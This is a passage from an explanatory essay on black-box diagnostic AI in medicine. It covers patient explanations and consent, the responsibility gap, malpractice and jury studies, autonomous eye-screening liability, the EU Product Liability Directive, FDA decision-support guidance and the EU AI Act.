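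The Korea Times' *Medical AI needs bedside manners* (2026) reports that 55% of professionals who use AI tell their patients they do, and that 80% of patients want clearer information about AI's benefits and risks. A patient could want that information without wanting to know how the AI reached a particular result.

### Telling her why

In *The Right to Understand in Health Care AI*, Ankolekar imagines a radiologist whose AI system gives a spot on a patient's lung an 87% chance of being cancer. The radiologist has that figure and a heat map, but when the patient asks why the computer thinks it is cancer, the radiologist realises that neither answers the question.

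Ankolekar thinks a useful explanation could cover what the system recommends, how confident it is and what that means in practice, where it is known to perform badly, and what else the patient could do. She suggests judging an explanation by whether patients can answer these questions after the appointment. She thinks they usually need this kind of information rather than a description of the algorithm. *Artificial Intelligence in Gastroenterology* adds that patients should be able to tell the algorithm's estimate from the doctor's recommendation.

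A doctor can give all of this without being able to trace the model's reasoning, provided the developer has tested the model properly. Many patients get less than this now. According to Ankolekar, European law gives patients some grounds for demanding an explanation of an AI recommendation but does not specify what a meaningful explanation would contain in a clinic.

More technical detail may not help patients. Ankolekar cites research suggesting that too much overloads them, and they then leave the decision to the doctor. Between 22% and 58% of EU citizens have difficulty finding, understanding and using health information. Many people may struggle to apply even a statistic like "30 in 1,000 women like you" to themselves.

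### Giving her a way to challenge it

Thomas Ploug and Søren Holm argued in 2020 that patients have a right to contest an AI diagnosis. They said that to do so, a patient needs information about the data the system uses, its possible biases, how well it performs, and how the work is divided between the system and the professionals. None of this requires anyone to follow the model's reasoning, so a black box could in principle meet their demand.

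The woman could use this information to ask whether the developer tested the model on women of her ethnicity or on the make of machine that took her mammogram. She could ask for a second mammogram to see whether the score stays the same. Her doctor could enter her age, family history and past biopsies into an ordinary risk calculator. If its estimate were 1%, she would have some reason to doubt the 3%, although the model may have detected something the calculator doesn't take into account.

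She still couldn't challenge the black box's result as well as the calculator's. If the calculator counted her aunt's cancer as her mother's, she could spot the mistake and get a corrected figure. If the black box had reacted to a scar from an old operation, she might be the only person in the room who knew about the scar, but she would have no reason to mention it. A heat map that highlighted the scar could prompt her to, even if it didn't show whether the score was right.

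A patient can't prove a forecast wrong with a clear MRI today or by staying healthy for five years. A right to contest the model is therefore less useful to her than to a patient whose diagnosis a biopsy can confirm or refute. It could still help patients as a group if hospitals record the challenges and look for patterns in them.

### What people choose when they can't have both

Sabine van der Veer and colleagues (2021) reported on two citizens' juries in Manchester and Coventry, with 36 members in all. Over five days, the jurors heard from experts and compared AI systems that were more accurate but harder to explain with systems that were less accurate but easier to explain. They favoured accuracy for stroke diagnosis and kidney transplants, but thought explanations mattered at least as much as accuracy in recruitment. The jurors had much more time to consider the question than most surveys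 allow, but 36 people is a small sample.

In 2022 Anne-Marie Nussberger and colleagues published seven studies with 2,475 participants. People liked AI decisions to be interpretable, and thought this most important when the stakes were high or resources were scarce. But when they had to choose between interpretability and accuracy, they put accuracy first in those same situations. A survey that measures only whether people want explanations will therefore overstate their opposition to black boxes.

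Many people want a doctor to have the last word. *Patients More Comfortable Than Doctors With AI-Driven Healthcare Decisions, Survey Finds* (Thompson, 2026) describes a West Health and Gallup survey of 5,330 American adults. In the survey, 56% said they would be comfortable with AI making decisions about diagnosis or treatment if their doctor could overrule it, while only 9% wanted AI to make medical decisions without a doctor's review. Doctors underestimated their patients' comfort with AI. Only 36% expected most of their patients to be comfortable with AI decisions that a doctor could change.

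This is a demand for oversight, but the experiments with radiologists suggest that oversight often does less than patients would hope. The woman's doctor is especially poorly placed to overrule her score, because he can't see anything in the mammogram that counts for or against it.

Patients' stated trust can also differ from their willingness to act. *Investigating Patient Trust and Intention to Act in AI-Supported Clinical Decisions* compared doctors working alone, with a rule-based risk score, and with AI. Participants trusted the doctor alone most and the doctor with AI least. But they preferred decisions made with the risk score, and were more likely to say they would act on those than on decisions made with AI. The researchers suspect that the label "AI" makes patients cautious. If so, the woman might take the same 3% more seriously from a points score than from AI, regardless of which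 was more accurate.

These were all hypothetical choices. Someone who prefers accuracy in a survey may feel differently when her own doctor can't tell her why she is at risk.

### Which explanations patients prefer

Patients who want an explanation may not want the one their doctor would choose. In *Doctors and Patients Differ in Explanatory Artificial Intelligence* (2026), physicians and people standing in for patients considered explanations of an AI's diagnosis. Both groups valued explanations based on causes and mechanisms, but the stand-ins reported significantly higher satisfaction with counterfactual explanations, which describe what would have changed the result.

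The format of an explanation also matters. *Exploring the Effect of Explanation Content and Format on User Comprehension* (2024) tested explanations of QCancer, a tool that predicts a person's risk of cancer, on members of the public and medical students. Participants reported less trust and felt they understood less with SHAP charts than with written explanations based on a simpler method. The simpler method had no clear advantage when its results were also shown as charts, so people seem to have liked the text more than the method.

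Feeling that one understands an answer is a poor guide to whether it is correct. Xu, who worked on the dermatology experiment, told Columbia DBMI that a fluent answer can seem more reasonable without being more correct. A patient is usually less able than her doctor to notice when this happens.

Counterfactual explanations, which come from rerunning the model with one fact about the patient changed, can also mislead. The new score shows how the model responds to the change, but a patient could easily take it as a prediction of what would happen to her body. For example, the pneumonia model that had learned the asthma pattern would have given a patient without asthma a lower predicted risk of dying if asthma were added to her record.

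## Who answers for a diagnosis nobody can explain

A patient who validly consents to act on a black-box diagnosis can still be harmed if it is wrong. Suppose the retinal model misses a man's serious diabetic retinopathy. His doctor tells him to come back in a year, and by then he has lost part of his sight. He may want an explanation, someone to blame, and money to live on.

A person is answerable for a decision if others can fairly ask her for her reasons. She is blameworthy if she did something wrong without a good excuse, and liable if the law makes her pay for the harm. Often only one or two of these apply. A surgeon may be answerable for an operation that went badly but not blameworthy, because she had good reasons for it, and a hospital may be liable for a nurse's mistake although its managers did nothing wrong.

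### The responsibility gap

Matthias, in *The responsibility gap* (2004), argued that nobody may be responsible for what a learning machine does. His argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. A person is responsible for an outcome only if she had enough control over it and knew the relevant facts.
2. Nobody can read what a neural network has learned or predict everything it will do.
3. Therefore, when such a machine makes a mistake that nobody could have foreseen, nobody is responsible for it.

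An ordinary machine has a manual that describes how it should behave. If the machine behaves as described, the operator is responsible for the results, and if it doesn't, the manufacturer is. Matthias thinks this way of assigning responsibility fails for learning machines because no manual can fully describe their behaviour.

One of Matthias's examples is a program that looks for lung cancer cells in biopsy samples, intended for rural areas without a senior pathologist. Its developers made it very unlikely to miss a cancer, but this also made it raise more false alarms. A false alarm can do a patient serious emotional and financial harm, but Matthias thinks it would be unjust to hold the programmer responsible, because the programmer did the best he could. An expert could check every result, but the program isn't needed where experts are available.

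The example is weaker than it looks, because the programmer decided which kind of error the program would make more often. He can give his reasons for that decision, and others can criticise them, so he is answerable for the false alarms even if he doesn't deserve blame. Matthias was also most worried about machines that keep learning after they leave the factory. The retinal model's weights stay fixed, so its maker can test exactly what clinics will use. Matthias says in a footnote that a statistical record doesn't settle who is responsible because it is no guarantee against error, but doctors have no such guarantee for any test they use.

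Clinicians already answer for results they couldn't reconstruct. A doctor who ignores a dangerously high potassium level can't excuse herself by saying she doesn't know how the laboratory's analyser works. The comparison is less helpful to the maker of a black box, because chemists can usually work out why a blood test went wrong, as they did when biotin interfered with some tests.

The doctor also controls whether to rely on the model, and for that decision she needs to know how well it works on patients like hers. A driver with worn brakes can't know where they will fail, but he is to blame for the crash if he knew they were worn. Similarly, a doctor may deserve blame if she knows that nobody has tested the retinal model with her camera and uses it anyway. If she uses a well-tested model as intended, knowing that it will miss some patients but not which ones, she can defend that choice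 and isn't to blame for a miss.

The hospital and the maker often have more control than the doctor who reads the model's score. The maker chose the training data, and the hospital decides whether anyone checks the patients the model clears. If managers replace the cameras without testing the model again, they bear more responsibility than she does.

A patient can still be harmed when everyone has acted reasonably. Matthias accepts that such cases are nothing new. If a technician steering a vehicle on Mars loses it in a sandstorm, nobody is to blame and society bears the cost. So the lack of anyone to blame is not in itself a responsibility gap. But a black box removes part of the answer a doctor can give the patient. Holm argues that clinicians must be able to justify their reasoning and understand the evidence they rely on. The man's doctor can tell him why she trusted the model, but nobody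 can tell him why it cleared his eye.

### Blaming the nearest person

In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) worries about almost the opposite problem, that people will find someone to blame too easily. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Elish argues that the human operator of an automated system may absorb the blame, which protects the technology but harms the operator.

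Elish's first example is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. No gauge in the control room showed the water level directly, so the operators inferred it from another tank, which stayed full. They concluded there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps. Over a third of the reactor's uranium core melted. Newspapers blamed human error. Elish accepts that the operators made the accident worse, but they acted on wrong information from a badly designed control room. The plant's managers had also put up with clogged filters for weeks rather than shut the reactor down.

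A radiologist working with a black box is in a similar position. She can overrule the model, and her hospital may tell patients that a doctor always has the final word, but the experiments with clinicians show that she often can't tell which of the model's results are wrong. If the hospital also expects her to read more scans because she has AI, she has less time to check the results.

This is a good reply to anyone who thinks putting a doctor in charge closes the responsibility gap, but it doesn't show that she is never to blame. If she didn't look at the scan, she could have done better without understanding anything about the model.

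### Negligence when the model is right or wrong

Under American malpractice law, a doctor is negligent if her care falls below what a competent doctor in her specialty would provide, and she has to pay if this injures the patient. *Potential Liability for Physicians Using Artificial Intelligence* (Price, Gerke and Cohen, 2019) applied this standard to doctors who follow or reject an AI's advice.

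Suppose a man has chest pain, but his heart tracing and blood tests look normal, and most doctors would send him home. A model flags a blocked artery from the same tracing. To act on the flag at once, the doctor would have to order a catheter examination, in which a cardiologist passes a thin tube into the heart's arteries. The procedure occasionally causes a stroke or serious bleeding.

| The model is | The doctor | What happens | Her likely position now |
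|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Follows it | The cardiologist opens the artery | No injury, so no claim |
| Right | Rejects it | He has a heart attack at home | Probably not liable, because she followed usual practice |
| Wrong | Follows it | The examination causes a stroke | Probably liable, because she departed from usual practice |
| Wrong | Rejects it | He goes home well | No injury, so no claim |

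If the model had agreed with usual practice, she would generally be legally safe in following it, even if both were wrong. In every case, her legal position depends on what other doctors would have done and hardly at all on the model's accuracy. AuntMinnie's *4 steps for physicians to influence AI legal issues* quotes Price and colleagues' conclusion that the "safest" use of medical AI is therefore "as a confirmatory tool". They add that this encourages doctors to give up much of what AI could offer. The advice matches Chan's co-pilot rule, except that its purpose is to protect the doctor rather than the patient's dignity.

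The legal position should change as more doctors use AI. HealthExec quotes the same article's prediction that doctors will be able to cite their reliance on AI as a defense well before courts hold them liable for rejecting it. One reason is that American courts usually accept a practice that a respectable minority of doctors follow. Once enough cardiologists act on such flags, the doctor in the third row could defend herself. The doctor in the second row would also stay protected as long as a respectable minority still ignored the flags.

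The public may already be more accepting of doctors who rely on AI than the courts are. In 2021 Kevin Tobia and colleagues gave about 2,000 Americans short descriptions of cases in which an AI advised a doctor. Participants generally thought the doctor had acted reasonably if she followed the AI's unusual advice, even when doing so injured the patient. They were less sure about doctors who rejected such advice.

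English law works in a similar way. Since *Bolam* (1957), a doctor has not been negligent if a responsible body of medical opinion accepts what she did, and since *Bolitho* (1997), judges can reject that opinion if it has no logical basis. In *Medical negligence in the age of statistically superior AI*, Berz (2026) argues that a model's better average accuracy doesn't by itself oblige a doctor to follow it. The model may be more accurate than the average doctor but not more accurate than the doctor using it, and it may do worse on groups that were rare in its training data. Berz argues that a doctor has a duty to follow the model only if regulators have approved it, an official body such as England's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) has endorsed its use, and the doctor can interpret the individual result.

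Official endorsement is a sensible condition, because a doctor can't validate a model alone. The demand for interpretation is harder to defend. Berz thinks heat maps and SHAP values could meet it, but these can look convincing when they are wrong. A doctor's duty to a patient might then depend on whether the software provides one of these explanations. Someone who agrees with London would reply that a doctor should need a reason to ignore a model's flag, even if nobody can interpret the model, when NICE has endorsed it for similar patients and the flag calls for nothing riskier than an ultrasound.

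Berz makes a stronger point about evidence. A patient normally has to prove that somebody was negligent, which is difficult if nobody knows how the model reached its result. She argues that if a hospital or company failed to keep or disclose records it controlled, English courts can infer that the missing evidence would have counted against it. This gives hospitals a reason to record each score, the version of the model that produced it and how the doctor responded, which they can do even when the model is a black box.

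No reported ruling from 2025 or 2026 appears to have decided a malpractice claim about a diagnostic AI. The closest American decision came in May 2025, when a federal judge in Florida let a mother sue Character.AI over her son's suicide and treated its chatbot app as a product for some of her claims. This matters to patients because American courts have often treated medical software as a service that only advises a doctor, which makes it hard to sue the maker for a defect.

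### What mock jurors decide

Chan foresaw that a doctor who stuck to her own diagnosis and was wrong might be accused of irresponsibility for not heeding the AI. Michael Bernstein and colleagues tested this in 2025 with 1,334 American adults, who read about a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed or a lung cancer. Versions of the story differed in whether the radiologist had used AI and whether the AI had found the abnormality.

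AZmed, which sells such software, reports in *AI radiology reduces errors and transparency reduces lawsuits* that 72.9% of participants sided with the patient when the AI had flagged a brain bleed that the radiologist had missed. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) reports that half did when the AI had missed the bleed too, but only a third did if they were also told how often a bleed is present when the AI says there is none. AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?* reports that participants who were told the AI's error rates also judged the radiologist less harshly when the AI had flagged the abnormality.

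Jurors have good reason to want those rates, because lawsuits give a distorted picture of a doctor's decisions. In the screening programme described earlier, the model flagged 116 people and was wrong about 98 of them. A radiologist who dismissed all 116 flags would be right 98 times, but none of those 98 patients would sue her for missing a disease. A jury would see only one of the other 18 cases, in which the model was right and she was wrong. Unless someone tells the jury about the 98, she will look careless for doubting the model, even though most of its flags were wrong.

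Whether a radiologist reads a scan before seeing the AI's result also affects how people judge her. In a second experiment, published in March 2026, 282 people read about a radiologist who missed a brain bleed that AI had flagged. In one version she read the scan once, after seeing the flag. In the other she read it both before and after seeing the AI's result. Penn State's *How AI integrated clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* reports that nearly 75% of participants thought she had failed in her duty when she read the scan once, compared with 53% when she read it twice. Penn State Health News' *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* (2026) describes the first group as almost 50% more likely to side against her, but an increase from 53% to 75% is about 40%.

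Reading a scan twice does show more care, but the experiments with doctors found little evidence that deciding before seeing the AI's answer makes the final diagnosis more accurate. A hospital that adopted double reading to protect its radiologists from blame could use up much of their time without catching more bleeds.

Participants in both experiments read a summary alone, whereas real jurors hear expert witnesses and argue with each other. Most claims also never reach a jury. The researchers asked about the radiologist's responsibility, so the results can't show whether people would rather have blamed the hospital or the AI's maker.

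### Eye screening without a doctor

Sara Gerke, one of Price's co-authors, told Medical Economics (2025) that physicians and hospitals bear the liability under current law. Her team held focus groups with 18 American and European surgeons, who generally accepted that they remain responsible when they use AI. But contracts can shift liability to others, and the maker of IDx-DR, the autonomous test for diabetic retinopathy, has accepted it.

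A family doctor's assistant photographs a patient's eyes, and software reports either that the patient has more than mild eye disease and should see a specialist, or that he should return in a year for another test. No doctor reads the photographs, so nobody at the clinic can overrule the result.

Michael Abràmoff, who founded the company, published the main trial with colleagues in 2018. Its staff had no experience of photographing eyes and received about four hours of training. The ground truth came from a specialist reading centre in Wisconsin, which used wider photographs and a second type of scan. Of 819 participants with complete results, 198 had more than mild disease, and the software flagged 173 of them. It cleared 556 of the other 621. (The slightly different rates given earlier include an adjustment for how the researchers recruited some participants.)

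The software cleared 581 people, of whom 25, or about 1 in 23, had disease it should have flagged. The company, now called Digital Diagnostics, carries malpractice insurance for the product and accepts liability for injuries that result from it. An insurer can price this coverage without knowing why the software missed any particular patient, because it knows roughly how often the software misses the disease and can estimate how much harm a year's delay does.

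The terms cover the software's errors when clinics use it as intended. The FDA authorised the software for adults with diabetes who don't already have a diagnosis of retinopathy, and not for people with symptoms such as persistent loss of vision. A doctor who used it on someone with those symptoms would be answerable for that decision, and so would one who didn't refer a patient it flagged. The software is designed to detect only diabetic retinopathy, so it would not be at fault for missing a patient's glaucoma, though a specialist might have noticed it.

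This is medicine's clearest answer to Matthias, because his lung cancer program and IDx-DR are both meant for places without a specialist. The patient knows whom to claim against, and the family doctor doesn't take the blame for a result she couldn't have checked. The American Medical Association has said since 2019 that makers of autonomous AI should accept this liability. The arrangement suits a narrow task with a known error rate. A company would find it much harder to insure a language model that gives advice about any disease.

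In January 2026 Utah began a broader pilot, in which an AI system from the company Doctronic renews prescriptions for long-term conditions without a doctor approving each one. It covers about 190 common drugs and excludes others, including painkillers that can be abused. Renewing a prescription involves judging that nothing important has changed, though it isn't a diagnosis. The company has malpractice insurance for the AI. Doctors review the first 250 renewals in each class of drugs, which should reveal common mistakes. But if the AI makes a dangerous mistake once in 1,000 renewals, there is a 78% chance that those 250 will include none.

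### Compensation without an explanation

If a model's maker hasn't volunteered to pay for harm, the patient has to rely on the law. The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), replaces a law from 1985. Law360's *EU Product Liability Directive 2024/2853* (2025) confirms that the new rules apply from 9 December 2026. They cover only products that companies put on the market after that date, so a patient harmed by an older product will still depend on the old law.

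The directive counts software as a product, and DataGuidance's *EU* (2024) notes that it treats the developer of an AI system as a manufacturer. A manufacturer is liable for harm from a defective product even if it was not negligent. A product is defective if it is less safe than people are entitled to expect. The injured person still has to prove the defect, the harm and the causal link between them, but the directive makes this easier.

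First, a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence, with some protection for trade secrets, if the claimant has enough evidence to make his claim plausible. If the company refuses, the court must presume that the product was defective. Second, as Chambers' *Defective by Design* explains, the court must presume a defect, the causal link or both if the claimant shows that they are likely but technical complexity makes them excessively difficult to prove. The directive's preamble gives the example of a claimant who would otherwise have to explain the inner workings of an AI system. The company can still try to rebut the presumption.

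The man whose disease the retinal model missed could therefore win without anyone explaining the miss, but he would need evidence that the model did worse than its maker promised, for example in patients like him or after a software update. If the maker promised a sensitivity of 87%, the model would be expected to miss 13 of every 100 people with the disease, so his miss alone doesn't make a defect likely.

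Suppose a faulty update had lowered its sensitivity from 87% to 70%. The model would then miss 30 of every 100 people with the disease, including the 13 it would have missed anyway. The chance that the fault cost him his diagnosis would be

(30 − 13) ÷ 30 = 57%

which is just enough under a rule that a cause must be more likely than not. If sensitivity had fallen only to 80%, the chance would be 7 in 20, or 35%, and he might well lose, although the model was defective and he was harmed.

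A patient whose disease was missed after a model update could check whether the update was responsible by running the old version on his photograph. If the old version flags the disease, the update caused the miss. Nobody needs to understand either version to run this test, but the maker has the old model and the clinic has the photograph. Access to both could therefore help him more than an explanation.

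The directive also generally lets a manufacturer escape liability if the scientific knowledge of the time could not have revealed the defect. Makers of black boxes may argue that nobody could have discovered a shortcut hidden in the model's weights. That argument should fail if tests at another hospital would have exposed the shortcut. The directive doesn't cover negligence by doctors or hospitals. The European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive to help people with claims based on fault but has withdrawn it, so those claims still depend on each country's law.

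The directive also doesn't help a patient who was harmed by a model that worked as well as its maker promised. Some countries compensate injured people without requiring proof of fault. New Zealand, for example, has a public scheme that covers many injuries from medical treatment. Such a scheme could pay the man for his lost sight even if the model, the doctor and the clinic had all met the expected standard. But if the public paid for every missed diagnosis, the maker would have less reason to reduce them.

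## What regulators require clinicians to be able to review

Unlike courts, which deal with a missed diagnosis after it has harmed someone, regulators decide in advance whether a company may sell its software. In the United States, that decision can depend on whether clinicians can check the software's reasoning for themselves.

### The American exemption

American law normally treats software for diagnosing or treating disease as a medical device, which usually means that its maker needs the FDA's authorisation to sell it. In December 2016 Congress made an exception for some software in the 21st Century Cures Act. The agency's current reading of that exception, dated 29 January, is in the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026). Software has to meet all four of these criteria to qualify:

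1. It does not analyse a medical image, a signal from a laboratory test, or a pattern such as a heart tracing.
2. It works from medical information, such as the diagnosis in a patient's record or a treatment guideline.
3. It supports or recommends decisions about prevention, diagnosis or treatment, and its user is a health professional.
4. It enables that professional to review the basis of a recommendation independently, so that she doesn't rely primarily on it.

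The FDA recommends that companies meet the fourth criterion by telling clinicians what the software is for, what patient information it uses, what data the developers relied on and how the software performed in validation studies. Clinicians should be able to judge whether those data represent their patients. The software should also point out problems with the individual case, such as a missing test result. These recommendations are not binding, and a company may satisfy the law in another way.

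### Looser wording since 2022

The FDA revised its 2022 guidance, *Clinical Decision Support Software*, on 6 January 2026 and made a small correction on 29 January. The table compares the corrected text with the 2022 version.

| | 2022 | 29 January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Describing the algorithm | A summary of its logic or methods | A summary of the general approach, in as much detail as suits the user, which could include the logic or methods |
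| Giving a single recommendation | Makes the software a device | Still fails the third criterion, but the FDA won't enforce the device rules if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria |
| Giving a risk score for a disease | Makes the software a device | The FDA dropped this statement and won't enforce the device rules for some scores |
| Supporting time-critical decisions | Fails the third and fourth criteria | Fails the fourth, and in the FDA's examples often the third as well |

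Gonzalez and Newberger (2026), in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, welcome the first change because it lets companies with complex or secret algorithms disclose less. But the FDA also added that the description should be enough for the clinician "to understand the basis of the recommendation". In both versions, the FDA states that it helps the clinician to see how the software applied its logic to her patient. A company can therefore leave out more about the algorithm in general, but it still has to explain the individual recommendation.

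In 2022 the FDA objected to single recommendations because of automation bias. It reasoned that clinicians are more likely to accept one answer uncritically than to choose uncritically from a list. In an experiment by Spitzer and colleagues, however, a list made radiologists more likely to adopt GPT-4's errors. This is only one experiment, but it suggests that patients lost little when the FDA relaxed this rule.

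The FDA's treatment of risk scores is harder to follow. The agency won't enforce the device rules for software that predicts future heart disease from a patient's weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test. It will enforce them if the same software predicts an event within the next 24 hours, or if it also uses genetic variants with no established relevance. Gonzalez and Newberger point out that nobody knows how far beyond 24 hours a prediction must look to avoid enforcement.

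The FDA's 2022 text already applied the time-critical test to both the third and fourth criteria, so less changed than the law firm Covington suggests when it describes the test as having moved from the third to the fourth. The FDA's reason is still that a clinician in a hurry is unlikely to have time to review anything.

### Review by a clinician or proof to the FDA

The retinal model reads photographs, so it fails the first criterion and is a device no matter how well its outputs can be explained. The same applies to interpretable image models such as AsymMirai. Once software is a device, the fourth criterion no longer matters, and the FDA can authorise it even if nobody can follow how it reaches its results, as the agency did with IDx-DR. By April 2026 the FDA had authorised more than 1,500 AI devices, 76% of them in radiology, according to BioSpace's *How AI-enabled Software as Medical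 Devices are Reshaping Regulatory Routes and Medicine*.

Under the law, a company whose software works from a patient's chart can therefore either show clinicians the basis of each recommendation or take its evidence to the FDA. CITI Program, which trains researchers, likewise concludes that the more of a black box a tool is to the clinician, the more likely the FDA is to regulate it as a device. If the software analyzes images, the company must take its evidence to the FDA.

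The FDA lists sepsis alerts, which search a patient's data for signs of sepsis and raise an alarm, as devices because they give a specific diagnostic output and support a time-critical decision. Neither reason depends on whether the model is opaque. Epic's first sepsis model, a logistic regression, would still count as a device if the company had published every weight. A nurse responding to an alarm has no time to review even a readable model, so the FDA asks for proof here too.

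The FDA's adoption of this position in 2022 shocked some experts, according to Discoveries in Health Policy's *FDA Releases Final Guidance on Clinical Decision Support Software* (2022). Epic's first sepsis model performed poorly, which supports the FDA's position. Still, an example in non-binding guidance doesn't show that the FDA has reviewed every sepsis alert now in use.

The FDA describes two programs that search a database of clinical studies, using the diagnosis and other details in a patient's record, and rank the approved treatments. The program that ranks cancer drugs is exempt from regulation as a device. It gives the doctor the full study reports and the basis for the ranking, and identifies the studies that best match the patient. The program that ranks depression treatments is regulated as a device because it doesn't provide the full reports or identify the best matches. The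 two programs could run on the same code. The maker of the depression program could either supply the missing information or apply to the FDA.

A third example, closer to a black box, is software that uses a woman's record and the radiologist's report to suggest what to do after her annual mammogram. Its developers trained it on 100,000 cases from 10 clinical sites. The FDA counts it as a device for three reasons. The company doesn't properly disclose the inputs. It gives no details of the development and validation data, such as the women's ethnicity and breast density. And the doctor can't find out which key variables influenced the recommendation.

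The maker of a black box could fix the first two problems with better paperwork. For the third, it might add SHAP values, but the FDA doesn't say whether such an approximation would be enough. If it were, a company could avoid FDA review by supplying an explanation that misleads the doctor, as SHAP values can. The FDA's guidance mentions "AI/ML techniques" only once, in a list of possible methods, and Covington criticises it for not addressing how AI products could meet the criteria.

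### Criticism from both sides

In *FDA's Final Clinical Decision Support Guidance*, the law firm King & Spalding argued that the FDA went too far in its 2022 guidance by adding tests that are not in the statute, which requires only that software support or provide recommendations. The firm's argument was about what Congress allowed and did not address whether the extra tests protected patients.

In *After FDA's pivot on clinical AI, we need AI safety research*, Goodman and Morgan (2026) worry that many generative AI tools that would probably have needed FDA approval under the old policy could now reach clinics without it. They also argue that making an AI's output explainable isn't enough, because researchers still have to find out how much information to give doctors, and when. Doctors could miss a patient's problem if they get too little information, or overlook important details if they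 get too much.

The experiments with clinicians support them, since even physicians who could read CORA's sources let most of its errors through. The FDA does not check the accuracy of exempt software before clinicians use it, and if they do no better with that software, most of its mistakes will reach patients.

However, FDA authorisation is often weaker proof than it sounds. Windecker and colleagues found that very few AI devices are supported by a randomised study. BioSpace reports that companies increasingly get devices authorised by claiming they are equivalent to one already on the market. London could therefore object to both routes, since neither reliably produces the trials he asks for.

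Vaidya (2026), in *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*, reports that health care provider groups are lobbying the FDA to make technology companies, rather than providers, responsible for the safety and performance of these devices, arguing that the companies are best equipped to evaluate them. The groups have an interest in this, because responsibility can bring liability. But their argument also counts against an exemption that depends on a busy clinician's ability to judge a validation study.

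Scott Gottlieb, a former head of the FDA, wants Congress to create separate rules for models that academic medical centres build and use themselves. RAPS's *Experts favor a new regulatory framework for clinical AI models* reports that he would neither regulate them as commercial devices nor leave them unregulated.

The FDA is also considering a different test for generative AI. Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input For Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026) reports that the agency published a discussion paper in August 2026 comparing the evaluation of these devices to credentialing physicians. Mondaq's *A US Discussion Paper On How To Regulate Generative AI-enabled Medical Devices* (2026) describes two stages. The developer would first test the device's medical knowledge, safety and communication outside the clinic, then confirm that it works in real or realistic clinical conditions. The second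 stage could range from testing the device on old records, to running it without using its output in patient care, to a randomised trial.

This would apply roughly the same standard to doctors and machines, as Zerilli and colleagues recommend. But the paper is not even draft guidance. One of its ideas is to accept more uncertainty before a device goes on sale and rely more on monitoring afterwards, which can be slow to reveal missed diagnoses.

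### Europe's AI Act

The European Union's AI Act places duties on "high-risk" systems. Legal 500's *Navigating The Tricky Borders Of AI Scribes In Healthcare* (2026) explains that a medical AI tool is high-risk if it is a medical device, or a safety component of one, and needs an assessment by a notified body. Notified bodies are independent organisations that certify devices. The retinal model would meet both conditions.

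Article 13 requires makers to design such systems so that users can interpret the output and use it appropriately. The instructions must state how accurate the system is, when it may be unsafe and, where appropriate, how it performs on particular groups of people. They must describe the system's ability to explain its output only "where applicable", so a system that can't explain its output isn't automatically illegal. Lawyers can still argue about what "interpret" means. For an ophthalmologist, interpreting a score of 0.87 might mean knowing how often patients with that score are ill, or it might also require knowing what in the photograph produced the score.

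Article 14 requires that the people overseeing a system be able to understand its abilities and limits, watch for automation bias, interpret its output correctly, and override it. An ophthalmologist can override a black box by ignoring it, but the experiments suggest that she will often ignore it in the wrong cases.

Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation of a decision that significantly affects them, but only if the AI system's use is on a separate list. That list includes emergency patient triage but not ordinary diagnosis. If triage software put a patient at the back of the queue, the patient could ask the hospital what part the AI played and what the main elements of the decision were. The man whose retinopathy the retinal model missed could not use this article.

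Makers of diagnostic devices don't have to comply with Articles 13 and 14 yet. Arnold & Porter's *Virtual And Digital Health Digest* (2026) reports that an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, took effect on 27 July 2026. The law postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, such as emergency triage, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

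The two articles may never apply directly to medical devices. The European Commission's proposed revision of the medical device rules would move devices to a part of the AI Act where the high-risk requirements don't directly apply. TÜV-Verband's *EU-Beratungen zu MDR/IVDR* objects that the Parliament and the member states had agreed only in May to leave medical devices fully within the act. TÜV-Verband's members have a commercial interest because they test and certify products, but the association is right that nobody knows how much of the lost protection the Commission would restore through later rules.

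On 3 December 2026 the Parliament's health committee adopted its position by 28 votes to 3, with 6 abstentions. Calea Europeană's *PE sprijină stimularea inovării și dezvoltarea de noi dispozitive medicale* reports that the committee wants to remove requirements that appear in both laws and to have the Commission write rules tailored to AI devices. The committee also wants health institutions to have rules on documentation and human oversight for high-risk devices. The full Parliament was due to vote between 14 and 17 December, and would then have to negotiate the final text with the member states.

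The revision would also change which software needs outside certification. Software that informs decisions about diagnosis or treatment is now in class IIa or higher, so a notified body must certify it. AboutPharma's *Regolamenti dispositivi* reports that the Commission would move software that only informs or guides care in non-serious conditions to class I, where the maker certifies its own product. That software would also stop being high-risk under the AI Act's present conditions. Europe would then have an exemption somewhat like America's, but it would depend on how serious the patient's condition is and how much the output influences care, rather than on whether a clinician can review the reasoning.

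### A refused phone contract

European data protection law may also entitle patients to an explanation. In case C-203/22, which the EU's Court of Justice decided in February 2025, a mobile phone company had refused an Austrian woman a contract of about €10 a month because an automated check rated her a poor credit risk. The credit agency, Dun & Bradstreet Austria, would not properly explain the rating.

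The court ruled that she was entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles the agency had actually applied to her data. The agency might meet this requirement by telling her how much different personal data would have changed the result, but not by just giving her a complex formula. If the agency claimed a trade secret, it had to show the information to the regulator or court, which would weigh its interests against hers.

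A plausible rationale that had no part in producing the result would not meet this standard. But the maker of a black box that works from health records could meet it with counterfactual explanations. The maker of the retinal model would find this harder, because a photograph has no single fact to change.

The right covers decisions that a machine makes alone. In an earlier case, the court held that a score can count as such a decision if its recipient relies heavily on it. The right might therefore cover an eye test that no doctor reads, or a model's diagnoses at a clinic where doctors nearly always follow them. Both cases were about credit, so it remains unsettled how courts would treat a diagnosis.

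### Australia and the World Health Organization

Australia regulates diagnostic AI as medical device software and asks makers for evidence of safety and performance. Its clinics use neural networks that check chest X-rays for more than 100 findings. Some writers on medical ethics claim that Australia restricts black-box AI in health care, but this is misleading as a description of its device law.

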